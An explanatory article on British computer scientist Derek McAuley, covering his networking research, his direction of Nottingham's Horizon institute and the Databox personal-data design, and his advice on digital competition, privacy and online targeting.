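# Derek McAuley: leadership of Horizon and public positions on data and AI

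## What was Derek McAuley's career, and what did directing Horizon involve?

Derek McAuley is a British computer scientist who worked first on networks and operating systems and later on personal data and the regulation of digital services. McAuley helped found Microsoft's research laboratory in Cambridge in 1997 and Intel's in 2002, joined the University of Nottingham in 2009, and led the Horizon Digital Economy Research Institute there until January 2024. Horizon studied how people and organisations use digital technology and personal data. It was funded mostly by UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the public body that funds most British academic research, and by UKRI's predecessor. McAuley was also deputy director of the UKRI Trustworthy Autonomous Systems Hub (TAS Hub), a research programme on machines and software that act with little human direction. McAuley also served on the panel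 that wrote *Unlocking Digital Competition* for the Treasury. Now an emeritus professor, McAuley says the technical work led to the policy work.

### Networks for voice and video

McAuley took a mathematics degree at Cambridge in 1982 and then a doctorate in computing. By the late 1980s, optical fibre and better switching chips had made gigabit-per-second networks plausible, fast enough to carry video, voice, images and text together. Existing networks suited either telephone calls or computer data, and neither kind handled the mixture well. *Protocol design for high speed networks* (McAuley, 1990) set out a family of protocols, the rules machines use to exchange data, for Asynchronous Transfer Mode (ATM). ATM splits all traffic into small cells of one fixed size, so speech never has to wait long behind a large file.

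A network can carry a video stream more easily than it can guarantee the stream a steady share of capacity. McAuley and Leslie (1997) give the example of a camera that averages 1 megabit per second (Mb/s) but peaks at 10 Mb/s, on a link with a capacity of 20 Mb/s. If the operator guarantees capacity for every peak, the link can take only two cameras. The operator can admit many more by assuming that the peaks will rarely coincide, but part of the picture will sometimes be delayed or lost.

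Fairisle, a local network that started at Cambridge in October 1989, let researchers test such promises with real traffic. The Science and Engineering Research Council and HP's Bristol laboratory supported it, and it used the protocols from McAuley's thesis. Leslie and McAuley (1990) explain in *Fairisle* how its switch worked. Every cell carried a label for the conversation it belonged to. A controller at the switch's input used the label to find the right exit and added a short routing tag with a priority bit, which the switch used to steer the cell. If two cells needed the same internal wire, one went through and the other waited at the input for another try. Each controller had its own ARM processor, so researchers could change the queueing rule by rewriting software. Leslie and McAuley called the result "a network simulator that happens to move user data". By December 1990 they had designed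 nearly all the hardware and built some of it. By 1994, according to Black and Leslie, other projects in the laboratory were running their own data over Fairisle.

A network's guarantee is of little use if the computer receiving the data can't keep up. In an ordinary workstation, the camera, display, memory and processor share one set of wires, called a bus, so a burst of disk activity can delay the video. McAuley, Leslie and colleagues built a machine called the Desk Area Network, which replaced the bus with a Fairisle switch. Its camera divided each picture into tiles of 8 by 8 pixels, marked each with its position, and sent them directly to the display or to another machine. The processor set up the connection but didn't handle the images unless a program needed to analyse them. Circuitry in the display stopped one stream from drawing in another's window.

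McAuley and Leslie concluded that a general-purpose machine could deliver video on time with hardware about as complex as a bus. The claim is fairly solid because they had a working prototype. Feeding video directly into the processor's fast local memory went less well. That part of the experiment showed the need for a more flexible memory controller, which in 1997 was still left for a new project.

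Operating systems had a similar problem. On most systems, a video program hands much of its work to services that other programs also use, so one program's demands slow down another's and the system can't easily tell which program used what. The universities of Cambridge and Twente worked on this problem in Pegasus, a European project that ran until October 1995. They built an operating system called Nemesis, which put most of its code into shared libraries that run inside each program's own process, as the University of Cambridge explains in *Nemesis* (2000). Nemesis can therefore track what each program uses and guarantee it a definite share of the processor, memory, disk and network. Some of this came directly from the Desk Area Network. On one make of workstation, for example, Nemesis imitated that network's display, and programs could draw on the screen without going through the operating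 system each time.

The Pegasus team was slower to develop applications. Its proposal had suggested a "Digital TV Director", which would run a video conference by locating whoever was speaking and turning the cameras. In August 1995, two months before the project ended, the University of Cambridge's *The Pegasus project* (1995) listed only experimental work and supporting infrastructure under applications.

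After five years as a lecturer at Cambridge, McAuley moved to a chair at the University of Glasgow, another of the sites that worked on Nemesis.

### Microsoft and the price of congestion

McAuley returned to Cambridge in July 1997 to help start Microsoft's first research laboratory outside the United States, a £50 million centre, according to Times Higher Education's *Cambridge Gates open* (1997). Roger Needham, a computer scientist and pro-vice-chancellor of the university, ran it. The Independent reported that McAuley was among Needham's first recruits, and the laboratory opened with three researchers. Microsoft gave Needham no clear agenda, except to avoid work its American researchers were already doing. Needham and McAuley, the assistant director, chose five research areas themselves, including security, according to Salon (1998).

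One problem McAuley worked on there was how to share a crowded internet link. Most internet traffic follows a protocol called TCP, under which a sender speeds up until the network loses a packet of data and then halves its rate. Every sender reacts the same way, whether the data belong to a surgeon's video call or an overnight backup. Telephone networks instead require a precise reservation and turn away the excess. In *Differential QoS and Pricing in Networks*, Key and McAuley (1999) wanted a third arrangement, in which the network sets a price for congestion and users decide how to respond. They built on work by the Cambridge mathematician Frank Kelly and others.

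The mechanism needs only a mark on a packet. When a link is congested, its router marks packets, and each mark is a charge to the sender. The sender's software has a budget, so many marks a second, and it speeds up while the charges stay below the budget and slows down when they exceed it. It settles where

payment per second = sending rate × price.

Suppose two users share a 10 Mb/s link, one willing to pay 1 unit a second and the other 4. Neither has to tell the network what the data are for. Each user's rate is their payment divided by the price. If the price settles where the link is just full, it equals the total payment of 5 divided by 10, or 0.5 units per megabit. The first user gets 2 Mb/s and the second gets 8. If the second user cuts the payment to 1, the price falls to 0.2 and each gets 5 Mb/s.

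In *Congestion Pricing for Congestion Avoidance*, Key, McAuley and colleagues (1999) give an economic argument for choosing this price over any other. They define the price of a link as the extra cost, in lost packets for instance, that one more unit of traffic causes, which economists call a shadow price. A planner who knew how much everyone valued bandwidth would give each user more until the value of the next unit equalled the sum of the prices along that user's route. A selfish user who faces those prices stops at the same point. Key and colleagues prove that the rates converge on this optimum, provided that each extra unit of bandwidth is worth less to a user than the one before and that congestion costs rise faster and faster as load increases. The first condition fits file transfers quite well but telephone calls badly, because a call is useless without a fixed rate. For such services,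 they suggest a broker who buys capacity at the fluctuating price and sells guarantees.

Ideally, a router would mark every packet that arrives between the start of a busy spell and the last packet lost in it. It can't do this because it can't predict at the start of the spell whether a loss will follow, and by the time one does, some of the packets have left. Key and colleagues list workable substitutes. The router can count how many packets it should have marked and mark that many later ones, or it can start marking once its queue passes a threshold.

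Key and colleagues tested the threshold version in a simulator. Eight senders with budgets of 1 to 8 marks a second, plus one ordinary TCP sender, shared a link of 80 packets a second for two minutes. The sender with the smallest budget got 1.8 packets a second and the one with the largest got 15.9, close to the proportions expected from the theory. Ordinary TCP got only 8.2 packets a second for 837 marks, while the sender with a budget of 7 got 14.0 for 835. A newer version of TCP that slows down in response to marks came much closer, with 12.0 packets a second for 845 marks against 13.2 for 853. They say that TCP receives "slightly" more marks for a given throughput, which is accurate for the newer version but understates the difference for the older one.

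This was one bottleneck with well-behaved senders. To study the harder question of what happens when users try to beat the system, Key and McAuley proposed an online game in which anyone could connect a program to a simulated network and compete to move data cheaply. They allowed for players who aimed to do the most damage to others at the least cost. They also pointed out a limit of the scheme, which is that load grows with the number of users when budgets are fixed. In their model of a link with a capacity of 100, budgets of 1 pushed the load past capacity as the number of users grew, while budgets of 0.05 kept it below.

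The payments need not involve money. A company could give its staff allowances of marks, much as mainframe operators once rationed computing time. But Key and colleagues concede that users have no reason to react to a price that means nothing to them. McAuley and the same three co-authors later obtained two American patents on congestion avoidance, in 2006 and 2010. McAuley also returned to operating systems with Rolf Neugebauer, applying the pricing idea in a paper on charging programs for the energy they use under Nemesis.

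### Intel and the start-ups

In July 2002 McAuley left to found a small Intel laboratory, or "lablet", in Cambridge. McAuley's papers from these years are mostly about optical switching, particularly how to route packets of data as light, at up to 100 gigabits per second, by spreading each packet over several wavelengths. McAuley did much of this work with university engineers. McAuley worked for Intel in Oregon for a year from August 2005, during which the company shut the Cambridge laboratory.

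McAuley then worked at two start-ups, XenSource and Netronome. XenSource, which later became part of Citrix, sold software that lets one physical computer behave as several separate ones. Netronome made processors for network equipment. McAuley's talks and papers in 2008 covered a topic relevant to both businesses, how several virtual computers can share one network device.

### What Horizon was

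Horizon began in 2009, the year McAuley arrived at Nottingham. It consisted of a research hub and a Centre for Doctoral Training. In *About us*, McAuley put the initial investment at £40 million, from Research Councils UK (the forerunner of UKRI), the University of Nottingham and more than 100 academic and industrial partners. That total included the hub's first research council grant of £12.6 million, funding for the doctoral centre, and contributions from the university and partners.

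The hub won two more grants, each about a third the size of the first. Horizon's *Digital Economy Research* (2025), a brochure that the institute published as its funding ended, gives the details:

| Programme | Period | Grant |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Digital Economy Hub | October 2009 to September 2015 | £12,610,085 |
| From Human Data to Personal Experience | August 2015 to July 2020 | £4,062,954 |
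| Trusted Data Driven Products | December 2020 to December 2025 | £4,075,505 |

Those come to about £20.7 million over sixteen years. Horizon also received money from larger national programmes, including the TAS Hub and PETRAS, a centre for the security of connected devices.

Horizon's research subject changed with each grant. It began with "ubiquitous computing", the phones and other devices that people carry everywhere and never switch off, and the trail of data they leave. In the second phase, McAuley wanted to move from analysing huge central stores of data to private and ethical uses of the data that people's own phones and watches collect. The best-known design McAuley contributed to in this area is Databox, a device that keeps a person's data at home. The third phase dealt with products that are partly physical and partly digital.

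More than 50 researchers worked at Horizon, including computer scientists, engineers, mathematicians, psychologists, sociologists, business researchers and artists. McAuley's own publications show the range of the work, with papers on fairground rides that respond to the rider's breathing, mapping the Tate's art collection, persuading office staff to save energy, design for dementia care and public trust in the NHS COVID-19 app. Horizon did much of its research in short projects with outside partners, and had worked with more than 200 by the end.

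Several lines of McAuley's research bear directly on his later advice to government. From 2015 to 2017 McAuley, Ansgar Koene, Elvira Perez Vallejos and others wrote about the ethics of research on people's social media posts, and about the filters that determine what each user of an online service sees. One of their papers describes juries that acted out digital dilemmas to get people to reflect on them. Another project, Defence Against Dark Artefacts, was about smart-home security. In 2021 Stanislaw Piasecki, McAuley and Lachlan Urquhart published an article on smart-home crime and security standards. Urquhart, who trained at Horizon's doctoral centre, now teaches technology law at Edinburgh.

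Training may be Horizon's most lasting contribution. More than 190 students have graduated from the doctoral centre, and the last of its fifteen intakes should finish in 2029. A separate scheme gave 12 researchers protected time to develop their own work as they moved toward a permanent academic post. Nottingham's School of Computer Science has since copied the scheme.

The rest of the record is harder to judge. Horizon counts 1,524 publications, 134 contributions to policy, 90 artistic and creative products, and 1,621 public events or activities that reached 275,131 people. These totals come from the institute's own celebratory brochure, and they measure how much Horizon did but show little about what changed as a result. The brochure also claims that McAuley's part in the Treasury's competition panel was "instrumental" to its recommendations, but gives no evidence for this.

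### McAuley as director

McAuley's title varied: the welcome page on Horizon's site, written some time after the institute won its first follow-on funding, is signed as co-director. By September 2022 the University of Nottingham was calling McAuley the director, and McAuley uses that title for the post that ended in January 2024.

In 2013 and 2014 McAuley spent a year away from Horizon as chief innovation officer of the Digital Catapult, which was then starting up. The Catapult is a government-backed centre that helps British companies adopt new digital technology. The University of Cambridge describes the post as "in residence". McAuley later took a short sabbatical to help former colleagues from the Cambridge Computer Laboratory set up Unikernel Systems. A unikernel is a program packaged with only the parts of an operating system it needs, which makes it small and quick to start. Docker,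 an American software company, bought the firm.

The Royal Academy of Engineering elected McAuley a Fellow in September 2022, one of 60 that year, for turning research into innovation and business value, according to the University of Nottingham's *Nottingham digital economy professor elected to Royal Academy of Engineering* (2022). The Academy's *Professor Derek McAuley FREng* describes a career "principally in industry, with key periods spent in academia". McAuley's own dates don't quite support that description, since they show about twelve years at Microsoft, Intel and the two start-ups, from 1997 to 2009, and thirteen at Nottingham alone by the time of the election. The Academy also credits McAuley with shaping "key systems now in widespread use", but doesn't name them.

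Boriana Koleva, also a professor at Nottingham, succeeded McAuley and led Horizon until its funding ended in December 2025. In the brochure, Koleva recalls directing the third programme, which began in 2020, so the two may have divided the work for some time before McAuley retired. McAuley has since continued to work freelance with the TAS Hub and Responsible AI UK, another UKRI programme.

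## How was Databox meant to give people control of their data?

Most online services copy users' data to their own servers and analyse it there. Users rarely see what a company has collected or worked out about them, and they have little say over what it does next. McAuley told Horizon (2017) that a company often takes a lot of personal data when it only wants a small statistic. People may not mind a company knowing how many cups of tea they drink in a day, but the second-by-second electricity readings that reveal this also show when nobody is home.

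Databox was meant to reverse this arrangement by having the company send its program to the data and get back only the answer. McAuley and colleagues took several years to reach that design, and their first attempt did not include a box.

### The Dataware Manifesto

In *The Dataware Manifesto* (2011), McAuley, Mortier and Goulding proposed leaving personal data where they were and giving each person control over what programs could do with them. They rejected the most obvious remedy, which was to make companies hand people everything they collected and keep no copy. People would then have to store and back up their own records, and a thief would find them all in one place. The law also requires some organisations, such as banks, to keep records.

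Databox was meant to give people control through a catalogue, an online service that listed every place holding their data. A company that wanted to use the data had to submit its application in pieces. Each piece named a data source, the code to run there, the destination for the result and a schedule. If the person agreed, the catalogue signed each piece using a secret it shared with the source. Any later change to the code or the destination would make the signature invalid, and the source would not run the code. If the signature was valid, the source ran the code, sent off the result and logged which data the code had used.

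In one example, a card company sees a purchase in Tokyo. The company doesn't need a history of the customer's movements, because it can ask one question, "Is Derek in Tokyo?" If the purchase is genuine, the company learns nothing new from the answer, since it already knows where the shop is.

McAuley and colleagues recognised that a signature proves nobody has altered a program since the person approved it, but doesn't help the person understand the program. They wanted an automatic way to describe a program's effects and tie the description to the code, but didn't yet have one. They had built a prototype catalogue and a connector to Facebook, and were still working on the first simple applications.

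### Human-data interaction

The next step was to say what control should mean for the person. Mortier, Haddadi and colleagues (2014), in *Human-Data Interaction*, a paper McAuley co-wrote, argued that researchers had studied how people use computers but paid too little attention to how people deal with the data that computers collect. They made three demands of any system that handles personal data:

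- **Legibility:** people should be able to understand what data a system uses and what it infers from them. One example is a regular "data statement" showing who has used a person's data and how. Disclosure alone isn't enough, because a full technical account may be incomprehensible.
- **Agency:** people should be able to act on what they learn, for instance by correcting a wrong inference or withdrawing permission.
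- **Negotiability:** people should be able to revise the terms as their circumstances, social norms or the law change. Someone who lets an energy company read the meter might want to reopen the arrangement when a lodger moves in.

Mortier and colleagues expected a few enthusiasts to manage their data all the time and many other people to check on it occasionally, out of curiosity or after something had gone wrong. They cite a survey of 1,464 British consumers in which 94% said they should be able to control the information organisations collect about them. The survey is good evidence that people like the idea of control, but it does little to show that they would spend time exercising it.

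### Inside the box

*Personal Data* (Haddadi, Howard and colleagues, January 2015) first proposed Databox. McAuley did not co-write that paper, but he did co-write the revised version, which appeared under the same title in October (Chaudhry, Crowcroft and colleagues, 2015). *Thinking inside the (Data)box* (2015), on the HDI Research group's website, presents Databox as human-data interaction turned into "a concrete system".

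The working version was a small computer for the home, running open-source software. It handled data in six steps:

1. Programs called drivers collect data from devices in the home and from the owner's online accounts, and put the data from each source in a separate store.
2. A developer publishes an app with a manifest, a notice listing the data the app wants, what it will do with them and who will receive the results. The box won't install an app that has no manifest.
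3. The owner authorises the app at installation, choosing which of the listed sources it may use and, if the device allows it, how often it may take readings.
4. The box turns those choices into rules and gives the app digital passes for the approved stores only.
5. The app runs on the box in a sealed compartment called a container. It has no direct connection to the internet, so its results have to leave through a separate export component.
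6. The box logs every query and every transfer. The owner can inspect the log and can remove the app at any time.

The single exit matters because phone apps are hard to monitor. McAuley told Horizon that an app could behave well on home wifi, where someone might be monitoring it, and differently on a mobile network.

Databox also partly addressed the manifesto's unsolved problem of explaining what a program does. Its developer toolkit rated each app's risk based on the app's components and how the developer had set them up. An app that sent data outside Europe or controlled the central heating would rate as riskier. The designers admitted that the rating was fallible. They also built a screen that showed data moving through an app stage by stage. In their example, an insurance app uses electricity meter readings to estimate how likely the home is to be occupied at each time of day. It combines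 those estimates with data on location, alarms and doors, then sends the insurer a single score. The insurer never sees the meter readings, but the score still depends on when people are at home.

In a hypothetical household, a meter that takes a reading every 10 seconds produces 8,640 readings a day. An app on the box adds them up and exports only the daily total, so the company can't see when someone boiled a kettle or went to bed. But a run of very low totals still suggests that the family is on holiday, and a sudden rise may mean that a guest has arrived. The total also covers everyone in the home, including people who never agreed to the app.

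Results that are harmless separately can also reveal more when combined. Suppose one app reports that a home used 9.0 kilowatt-hours in a day, and another app from the same company reports 7.8 between 6 a.m. and midnight. The company can subtract to learn that the home used 1.2 overnight, which neither app was supposed to reveal.

Descriptions of Databox differ on where the data sit. McAuley told Horizon that with Databox "you never have to give your data away". Chaudhry and colleagues write more cautiously that the data can stay in many places while the box keeps the index and controls access. They also expected Facebook and Gmail to keep receiving personal data in exchange for their services. According to the Royal Academy of Engineering's *Towards trusted data sharing*, the team was still discussing whether the box should archive data at all, and didn't want to create a "honey pot" for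 hackers. McAuley's promise therefore fits a sensor that sends data only to the box, but can't apply to data that a company already holds.

### What the designers thought might go wrong

The January version of *Personal Data* lists availability, trust, complexity and usability as obstacles, while the October version, the one McAuley signed, lists trust, usability and cost.

A box at home is harder to keep available than a data centre. The owner may need it while travelling, and it has to survive power cuts and lost connections. Firewalls and other equipment often stop outside devices from reaching a computer in the home. Sending everything through a cloud service would help, but then the owner would have to trust the cloud company again.

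Owners also have to put a lot of trust in Databox's software. Chaudhry and colleagues concede that a system with access to all of someone's data could be far more intrusive than any one company's records. Their safeguards were to let the owner keep the encryption keys, to publish the source code and to use a physical device the owner could unplug. These precautions are sensible, though few owners could check the code themselves.

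The January version illustrates the complexity with one author's attempt to gather a personal archive. The archive came to more than 55 gigabytes, covered over ten years, and included bank statements, children's health records, sleep data and data from the defunct social network Orkut. No single part was especially difficult, but the formats and login systems all differed, and keeping the collection up to date took considerable effort. Databox would have to hide this work from its owner while still explaining the consequences of each choice.

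Data about several people are a deeper problem, because better software can't settle who has the right to decide. Someone may avoid Gmail, but Google still gets the emails they send to Gmail users. The later Databox design let members of a household share data stores, and could require everyone's consent before anyone deleted shared data. This helps people with an account on the box, but not their visitors.

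Chaudhry and colleagues suggested that services could charge people who refuse to share their data, but they didn't know how many would pay. Perera, Wakenshaw and colleagues, including McAuley, proposed a market for personal data instead in *Valorising the IoT Databox* (2016). In their example, Jane lets an energy company use data from her smart plugs, and in return it tells her the best times to run the washing machine. They also explained that such a market might never start, because companies have little reason to return data to customers who have no system to receive them, and customers have little reason to buy a system while companies keep the data.

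### The law on data in the home

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect in May 2018, offered a way out of that deadlock by letting people obtain their data in a machine-readable form and move it to another service. In *Realising the Right to Data Portability for the Domestic Internet of Things*, Urquhart, Sailaja and McAuley (2018) saw devices like Databox as a place to store the data and control who uses it next.

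The right covers data that a person supplies and data that a device observes, but not what the company infers from them. Urquhart and colleagues give the example of a learning thermostat. The householder could probably claim its record of people moving about, but not the heating schedule that the company's algorithm produced from it. A Databox owner might therefore receive years of raw readings without the inferences that made them useful. The right also applies only when the company relies on consent or a contract as its legal basis.

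Moving the processing into the home also makes it less clear who is legally responsible for it. With a cloud service, the company normally decides why and how to process the data, which makes it the data controller. With Databox, the developer writes the app and the owner chooses which data it may use. McAuley examined this question in a 2020 article with Chen, Edwards and Urquhart, *Who is responsible for data processing in smart homes?* It covers joint controllership, where parties that decide together share responsibility, and the household exemption, which excludes purely domestic activity from data protection law. The more control Databox gives its owner, the stronger the case for treating the owner as a controller too, with duties toward people such as a lodger or cleaner. The exemption might remove those duties, but it is harder to call the activity purely domestic when an app sends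 results to a company.

*Putting the Right P in PIMS*, a 2022 paper by Piasecki, Chen and McAuley, discussed vulnerable people. PIMS are personal information management systems, such as Databox. Databox relies on somebody reading a manifest and making a sensible choice, which a young child can't do and a person with dementia may not be able to do. The person who runs the box may also be someone others in the home need protection from. For example, a log of doors opening and lights going on would be very useful to a controlling partner.

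### What became of Databox

The Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council gave the project £1.2 million, according to the Royal Academy of Engineering. Nottingham, Cambridge and Imperial College London did the research, and the industrial partners included the BBC, BT and Microsoft. Horizon and the BBC helped develop the first working version, which supported apps such as a programme guide that adapted to what a household watched, according to Horizon's *Databox*. Version 0.5.0 followed in August 2018, according to Horizon's *Mid Term Review Impact Highlights* (2019). A second round of funding ran until 31 May 2020.

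There is little evidence from users. Lodge, Brown and Crabtree showed the app-building toolkit to more than 3,000 people at developer and industry events, and present the feedback in *Enabling Trusted App Development @ The Edge* (2018). Demonstrations to developers don't show much about whether families could live with the box. When the Royal Academy of Engineering wrote its case study, the team was still planning user studies on how to present the log.

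The BBC says that from 2019 it built a prototype called BBC Box on top of Databox, to see whether it could offer personalised services while leaving audiences in control. Living With Data's *How is data used on BBC Box?* says the prototype brought together records of what people watched and listened to, and let them decide who could use those records. *Personal data stores* (2021) describes the BBC's wider research, which included a survey of more than 1,500 people and a two-week study of 25 participants under 35, with a live trial. That research concerns personal data stores in general, so it shouldn't be counted as a trial of Databox.

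There is little sign that Databox is in use in 2026. Its code was still public in 2025, when the software registry ecosyste.ms listed it under a licence that lets anyone reuse it, but the listing doesn't show that anyone is still developing the system or running it at home.

Like Databox, the OpenPDS project gives companies answers and keeps the raw data, while the Hub-of-All-Things can give an app the raw data in return for a service. FreedomBox is a home server that lets people run their own websites, file sharing and encrypted messaging on a computer that costs about $60, according to the FreedomBox Foundation's *About FreedomBox*. Its owners can do without some companies' services, whereas Databox owners install companies' apps on their device.

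### Adding noise before sharing

McAuley later worked on another way to limit what others can learn from shared data. In 2023 Perez, Wong, Mortier, McAuley and others published *Locally Differentially Private Embedding Models in Distributed Fraud Prevention Systems*. An embedding model turns a complicated record, such as a series of payments, into a list of numbers that other software can compare. "Locally" means that whoever holds the data adds random noise before sharing it, so the recipient never gets the exact values.

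Differential privacy puts a limit on how much the recipient can learn. A randomised procedure M satisfies the local version if, for any two possible inputs x and x′ and any output y,

Pr[M(x) = y] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(x′) = y].

No output can be more than e^ε times as likely under one input as under another. A smaller ε means more privacy, because the real input is harder to infer from the output.

In the simplest case, each person is asked a yes-or-no question and answers truthfully with probability 3/4, giving the opposite answer with probability 1/4. Someone whose true answer is yes is then three times as likely to say "yes" as someone whose true answer is no, so ε = ln 3, or about 1.1. Nobody can be sure of any one person's true answer, but an analyst can still estimate the total. If the true answer is yes for 300 people out of 1,000, about 225 of them will say "yes", along with about 175 of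 the other 700. From those 400 yeses, the analyst can work back to 300, with a typical error of around 27 people. Repeating the question weakens privacy. If each person answers twice, with fresh randomness each time, the ratio can reach 9 and ε doubles.

Unlike differential privacy, Databox limits which program can run and what may leave, but the result that leaves can be exact, as with the daily electricity total. Its protection depends on the owner choosing well and the software enforcing those choices. The differential privacy limit holds whatever else the recipient knows, as long as the software adds the noise correctly. Noise makes results less accurate, which is awkward in fraud prevention, where the aim is to spot the one unusual account that noise tends to hide. It also gives people no say over their data, since a bank could add it without asking its customers. The two methods can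 be combined, and Chaudhry and colleagues had already suggested differential privacy as one way for Databox to answer queries. An app could add noise to the daily total before sending it, and the owner could still refuse to install the app.

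## What did McAuley advise on platforms, privacy and connected devices?

Databox depended on companies releasing data that they had little commercial reason to share. In September 2018 McAuley began working on that problem for the government, as the computer scientist on the Digital Competition Expert Panel. The Chancellor of the Exchequer set up the panel to advise on competition among digital companies. The government's *Digital Competition Expert Panel* (2019) lists Jason Furman, a Harvard economist who had advised President Obama, as chair, and Diane Coyle, Amelia Fletcher and Philip Marsden as the other members. All five signed the panel's report, which doesn't show who proposed what.

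### Why digital markets tip

The panel's reasoning began with "tipping", in which one company takes most of a market once it reaches a certain size. Suppose two equally good social networks have 1,000 members each, and one gains 200 more by luck. Most newcomers will join the larger one because more of their friends are there, and this network effect widens the gap. The larger service also collects more data, which helps it improve its product and target adverts. A rival with a better product may still fail, because anyone who switches leaves their contacts and history behind. The Digital Competition Expert Panel's *Unlocking digital competition* (2019) adds other causes, including default settings, strong brands and difficulty raising money.

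The panel worried mainly that a dominant company with little to fear from newcomers would innovate less. It didn't object to size itself, since a company may grow because its product is better. It also doubted that new technology would dislodge the leaders the way the personal computer had weakened IBM, because AI might favour the companies that already held the most data. That forecast has held up only partly. People increasingly search with ChatGPT and Perplexity, both from newer companies. In September 2026 the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), the UK's competition regulator, proposed letting AI assistants appear among the search services that Google must offer its users (CMA, 2026).

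### What the panel proposed

The panel wanted the government to create a digital markets unit. The unit's first task would be to develop a code of conduct for companies with "strategic market status", meaning lasting power over a bottleneck other businesses must pass through. Competition authorities normally investigate a company after the harm has happened, and a case can take years. With a code, everyone would know the rules in advance.

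The second task was data mobility, which would let people move their data to another service or share it with one. The panel's model was Open Banking, under which the nine largest financial institutions had to let customers share account data with other firms. The panel also wanted more open standards, because when people move their data, their friends remain on the old service. With email, for example, people can change provider and still write to everyone they know because all the providers use the same standard.

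The third task was data openness. In some markets, the unit could require a company to give rivals access to anonymised or non-personal data if lack of data was the main thing keeping them out.

The panel didn't expect companies to do all this voluntarily. Phone companies let customers keep their numbers only when regulators required it, and a dominant platform also has a reason to make leaving difficult.

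The panel also wanted stricter control of mergers. The five largest digital companies had made more than 400 acquisitions in ten years, and no competition authority had blocked one. Under the existing test, the CMA could block a merger only if it would probably reduce competition. The panel wanted the CMA to consider the size of the harm too. For example, a merger might save consumers £20 million, but the start-up involved might have a 30% chance of becoming a rival worth £500 million to them. The expected loss would be £150 million, far more than the saving. Under the existing test, the CMA still couldn't block the merger, because the start-up probably wouldn't have become a rival anyway.

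Horizon Digital Economy Research's *Horizon Director Professor McAuley* quotes McAuley's own comment that in competitive markets "privacy and quality of service can be differentiating factors". The sentence is almost identical to one in the panel's introduction, so it reveals little about McAuley's separate view. The panel had no remit to make recommendations on privacy, but it hoped that people with a real choice of services could pick one that took less of their data.

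### The innovation objection

The usual objection to such rules is that they slow down the most innovative companies. Google made this argument in October 2025, when the CMA brought its search business under the new regime. The company, which had an obvious interest in avoiding the measures under discussion, warned that many of them would hold back British innovation and delay new products.

The panel had accepted part of this argument. It rejected breaking up large companies because that could damage services that benefit consumers and innovation. The Disruptive Competition Project's *Furman Report on Digital Competition Urges Adoption of Pro-Competition Policies* welcomed this decision. It appeared on a site run by the Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group that represents Google and other large technology companies. The panel also admitted that regulators know far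 less than the companies do, and that slow or unpredictable rules are especially harmful in fast-moving markets.

Its answer was to apply the code only to the most powerful companies and to write it with the industry's help. Other companies could then enter the market more easily, and the threat of new rivals would push the leaders to keep improving. That argument is plausible, but it depends on how the regulator behaves. A badly written rule could still delay a useful product without helping any rival.

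### What became of the proposals

The CMA (2019) welcomed the report the day it came out, but warned that its capacity for new projects depended on the Brexit negotiations. It completed one recommended project, a study of digital advertising, in July 2020. The main proposals took much longer. Parliament passed the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act in 2024, and the new regime began on 1 January 2025, according to the CMA (2025).

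The Act follows the panel's basic design but didn't adopt its merger test. The CMA can designate a company only if its turnover exceeds £1 billion in the UK or £25 billion worldwide, and must first carry out an investigation and a public consultation. It must find that the company has substantial and entrenched market power and a position of strategic significance. Designation doesn't imply wrongdoing or impose any rules automatically. The CMA then writes "conduct requirements" for that company, so no single code applies to every company.

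| Company and activity | Designation | Position in early December 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Google: search | 10 October 2025 | Rules since June 2026 on publishers, ranking and data portability |
| Apple: mobile platform | 22 October 2025 | Commitments since April 2026; two further rules at the proposal stage |
| Google: mobile platform | 22 October 2025 | Commitments since April 2026; one further rule at the proposal stage |
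| Microsoft: business software | Proposal, 16 October 2026 | Final decision due by 13 February 2027 |

The first rule came on 3 June 2026, more than seven years after the report. The CMA says it lets publishers stop Google from using their content in its AI search features. Two more rules followed on 17 June, requiring Google to rank ordinary search results by objective criteria and to let people send their search data to other companies.

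The portability rule is the closest match to the panel's plans. The CMA's *Google search data portability conduct requirement* (2026) requires Google to provide the tools free of charge. Google already offered such a tool voluntarily, and the rule made it a legal duty. The CMA expects companies to use the data for things like discount codes and travel suggestions, which is useful but very different from helping a new search engine challenge Google. The rule also reverses the Databox approach, because the raw data go to the other company. None of the June rules requires Google to share anonymised data with rivals, which was the panel's third remedy.

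The CMA began its regulation of Apple and Google's mobile platforms with voluntary commitments on how the companies review and rank apps. It said this would help businesses immediately, without a long formal process, and that it would impose rules if the companies failed to deliver. PPC Land's *UK watchdog lets Apple and Google write their own rulebook* reports criticism from competition lawyers, who said the companies had won treatment that smaller firms couldn't get. In July 2026 the CMA's chief executive, Sarah Cardell, told a Lords committee that the commitments' success would depend on monitoring and enforcement.

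The CMA has since moved toward formal rules where more money is at stake. In June 2026 it proposed letting developers direct customers to offers outside the app stores, which Wolters Kluwer's *The CMA’s Steering Fee Framework for Apple and Google* describes as central to the platforms' revenue. In October it proposed a rule on access to the iPhone's contactless chip. It was still considering this in early December, according to its *Apple’s mobile platform*. The CMA's *Proposed decision* (2026) would make Microsoft the third company in the regime.

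It is too early to say whether any of this has increased competition, because Google has until mid-December 2026 to comply with the ranking rule.

### Who should answer for targeting and algorithms

McAuley gave oral evidence to the House of Commons Science and Technology Committee in 2014 for its inquiry into social media data. In later advice on social media data, he said government shouldn't base policy on what a platform's users post, because they aren't a representative sample of the public. Few privacy advocates use Facebook, for example.

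Three months after the panel reported, McAuley and Chen (2019) submitted *Response to Call for Evidence for the Review of Online Targeting* in a personal capacity to the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, a government advisory body. They explained that advertising networks use cookies and other identifiers to follow a person across websites and devices, then build a profile of the person's likely interests. When the person opens another page, the system chooses a matching advert or runs an instant auction in which advertisers bid to show one. The companies involved share details such as age group, postcode and interests with each other.

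McAuley and Chen were as worried about accurate profiles as about mistaken ones. A correct guess that someone is ill or prone to gambling could help a company exploit that person. They said of targeting methods that it was "for those adopting them to prove they are acting responsibly". This is sensible because the company has the records, while a customer who pays a higher price may never see what others paid. But McAuley and Chen didn't say what proof would be enough.

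They also wanted legal backing for "do not track", a browser setting that asks every website not to follow the user. They said that the advertising industry had undermined the voluntary version and that people couldn't keep considering a separate consent request on every site. This is a problem for the panel's hope that companies will compete on privacy, because a company gains little by offering better terms if people are too tired to read them.

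Advertisers complained that strict data law would let American and Chinese rivals overtake them. McAuley and Chen replied that EU law binds every company competing for the EU market, wherever it is based. Their reply addresses competition inside Europe, but a foreign company can still develop its methods in a less regulated home market. They described British enforcement against unfair targeting as "minimal" and said any new law would also depend on better enforcement.

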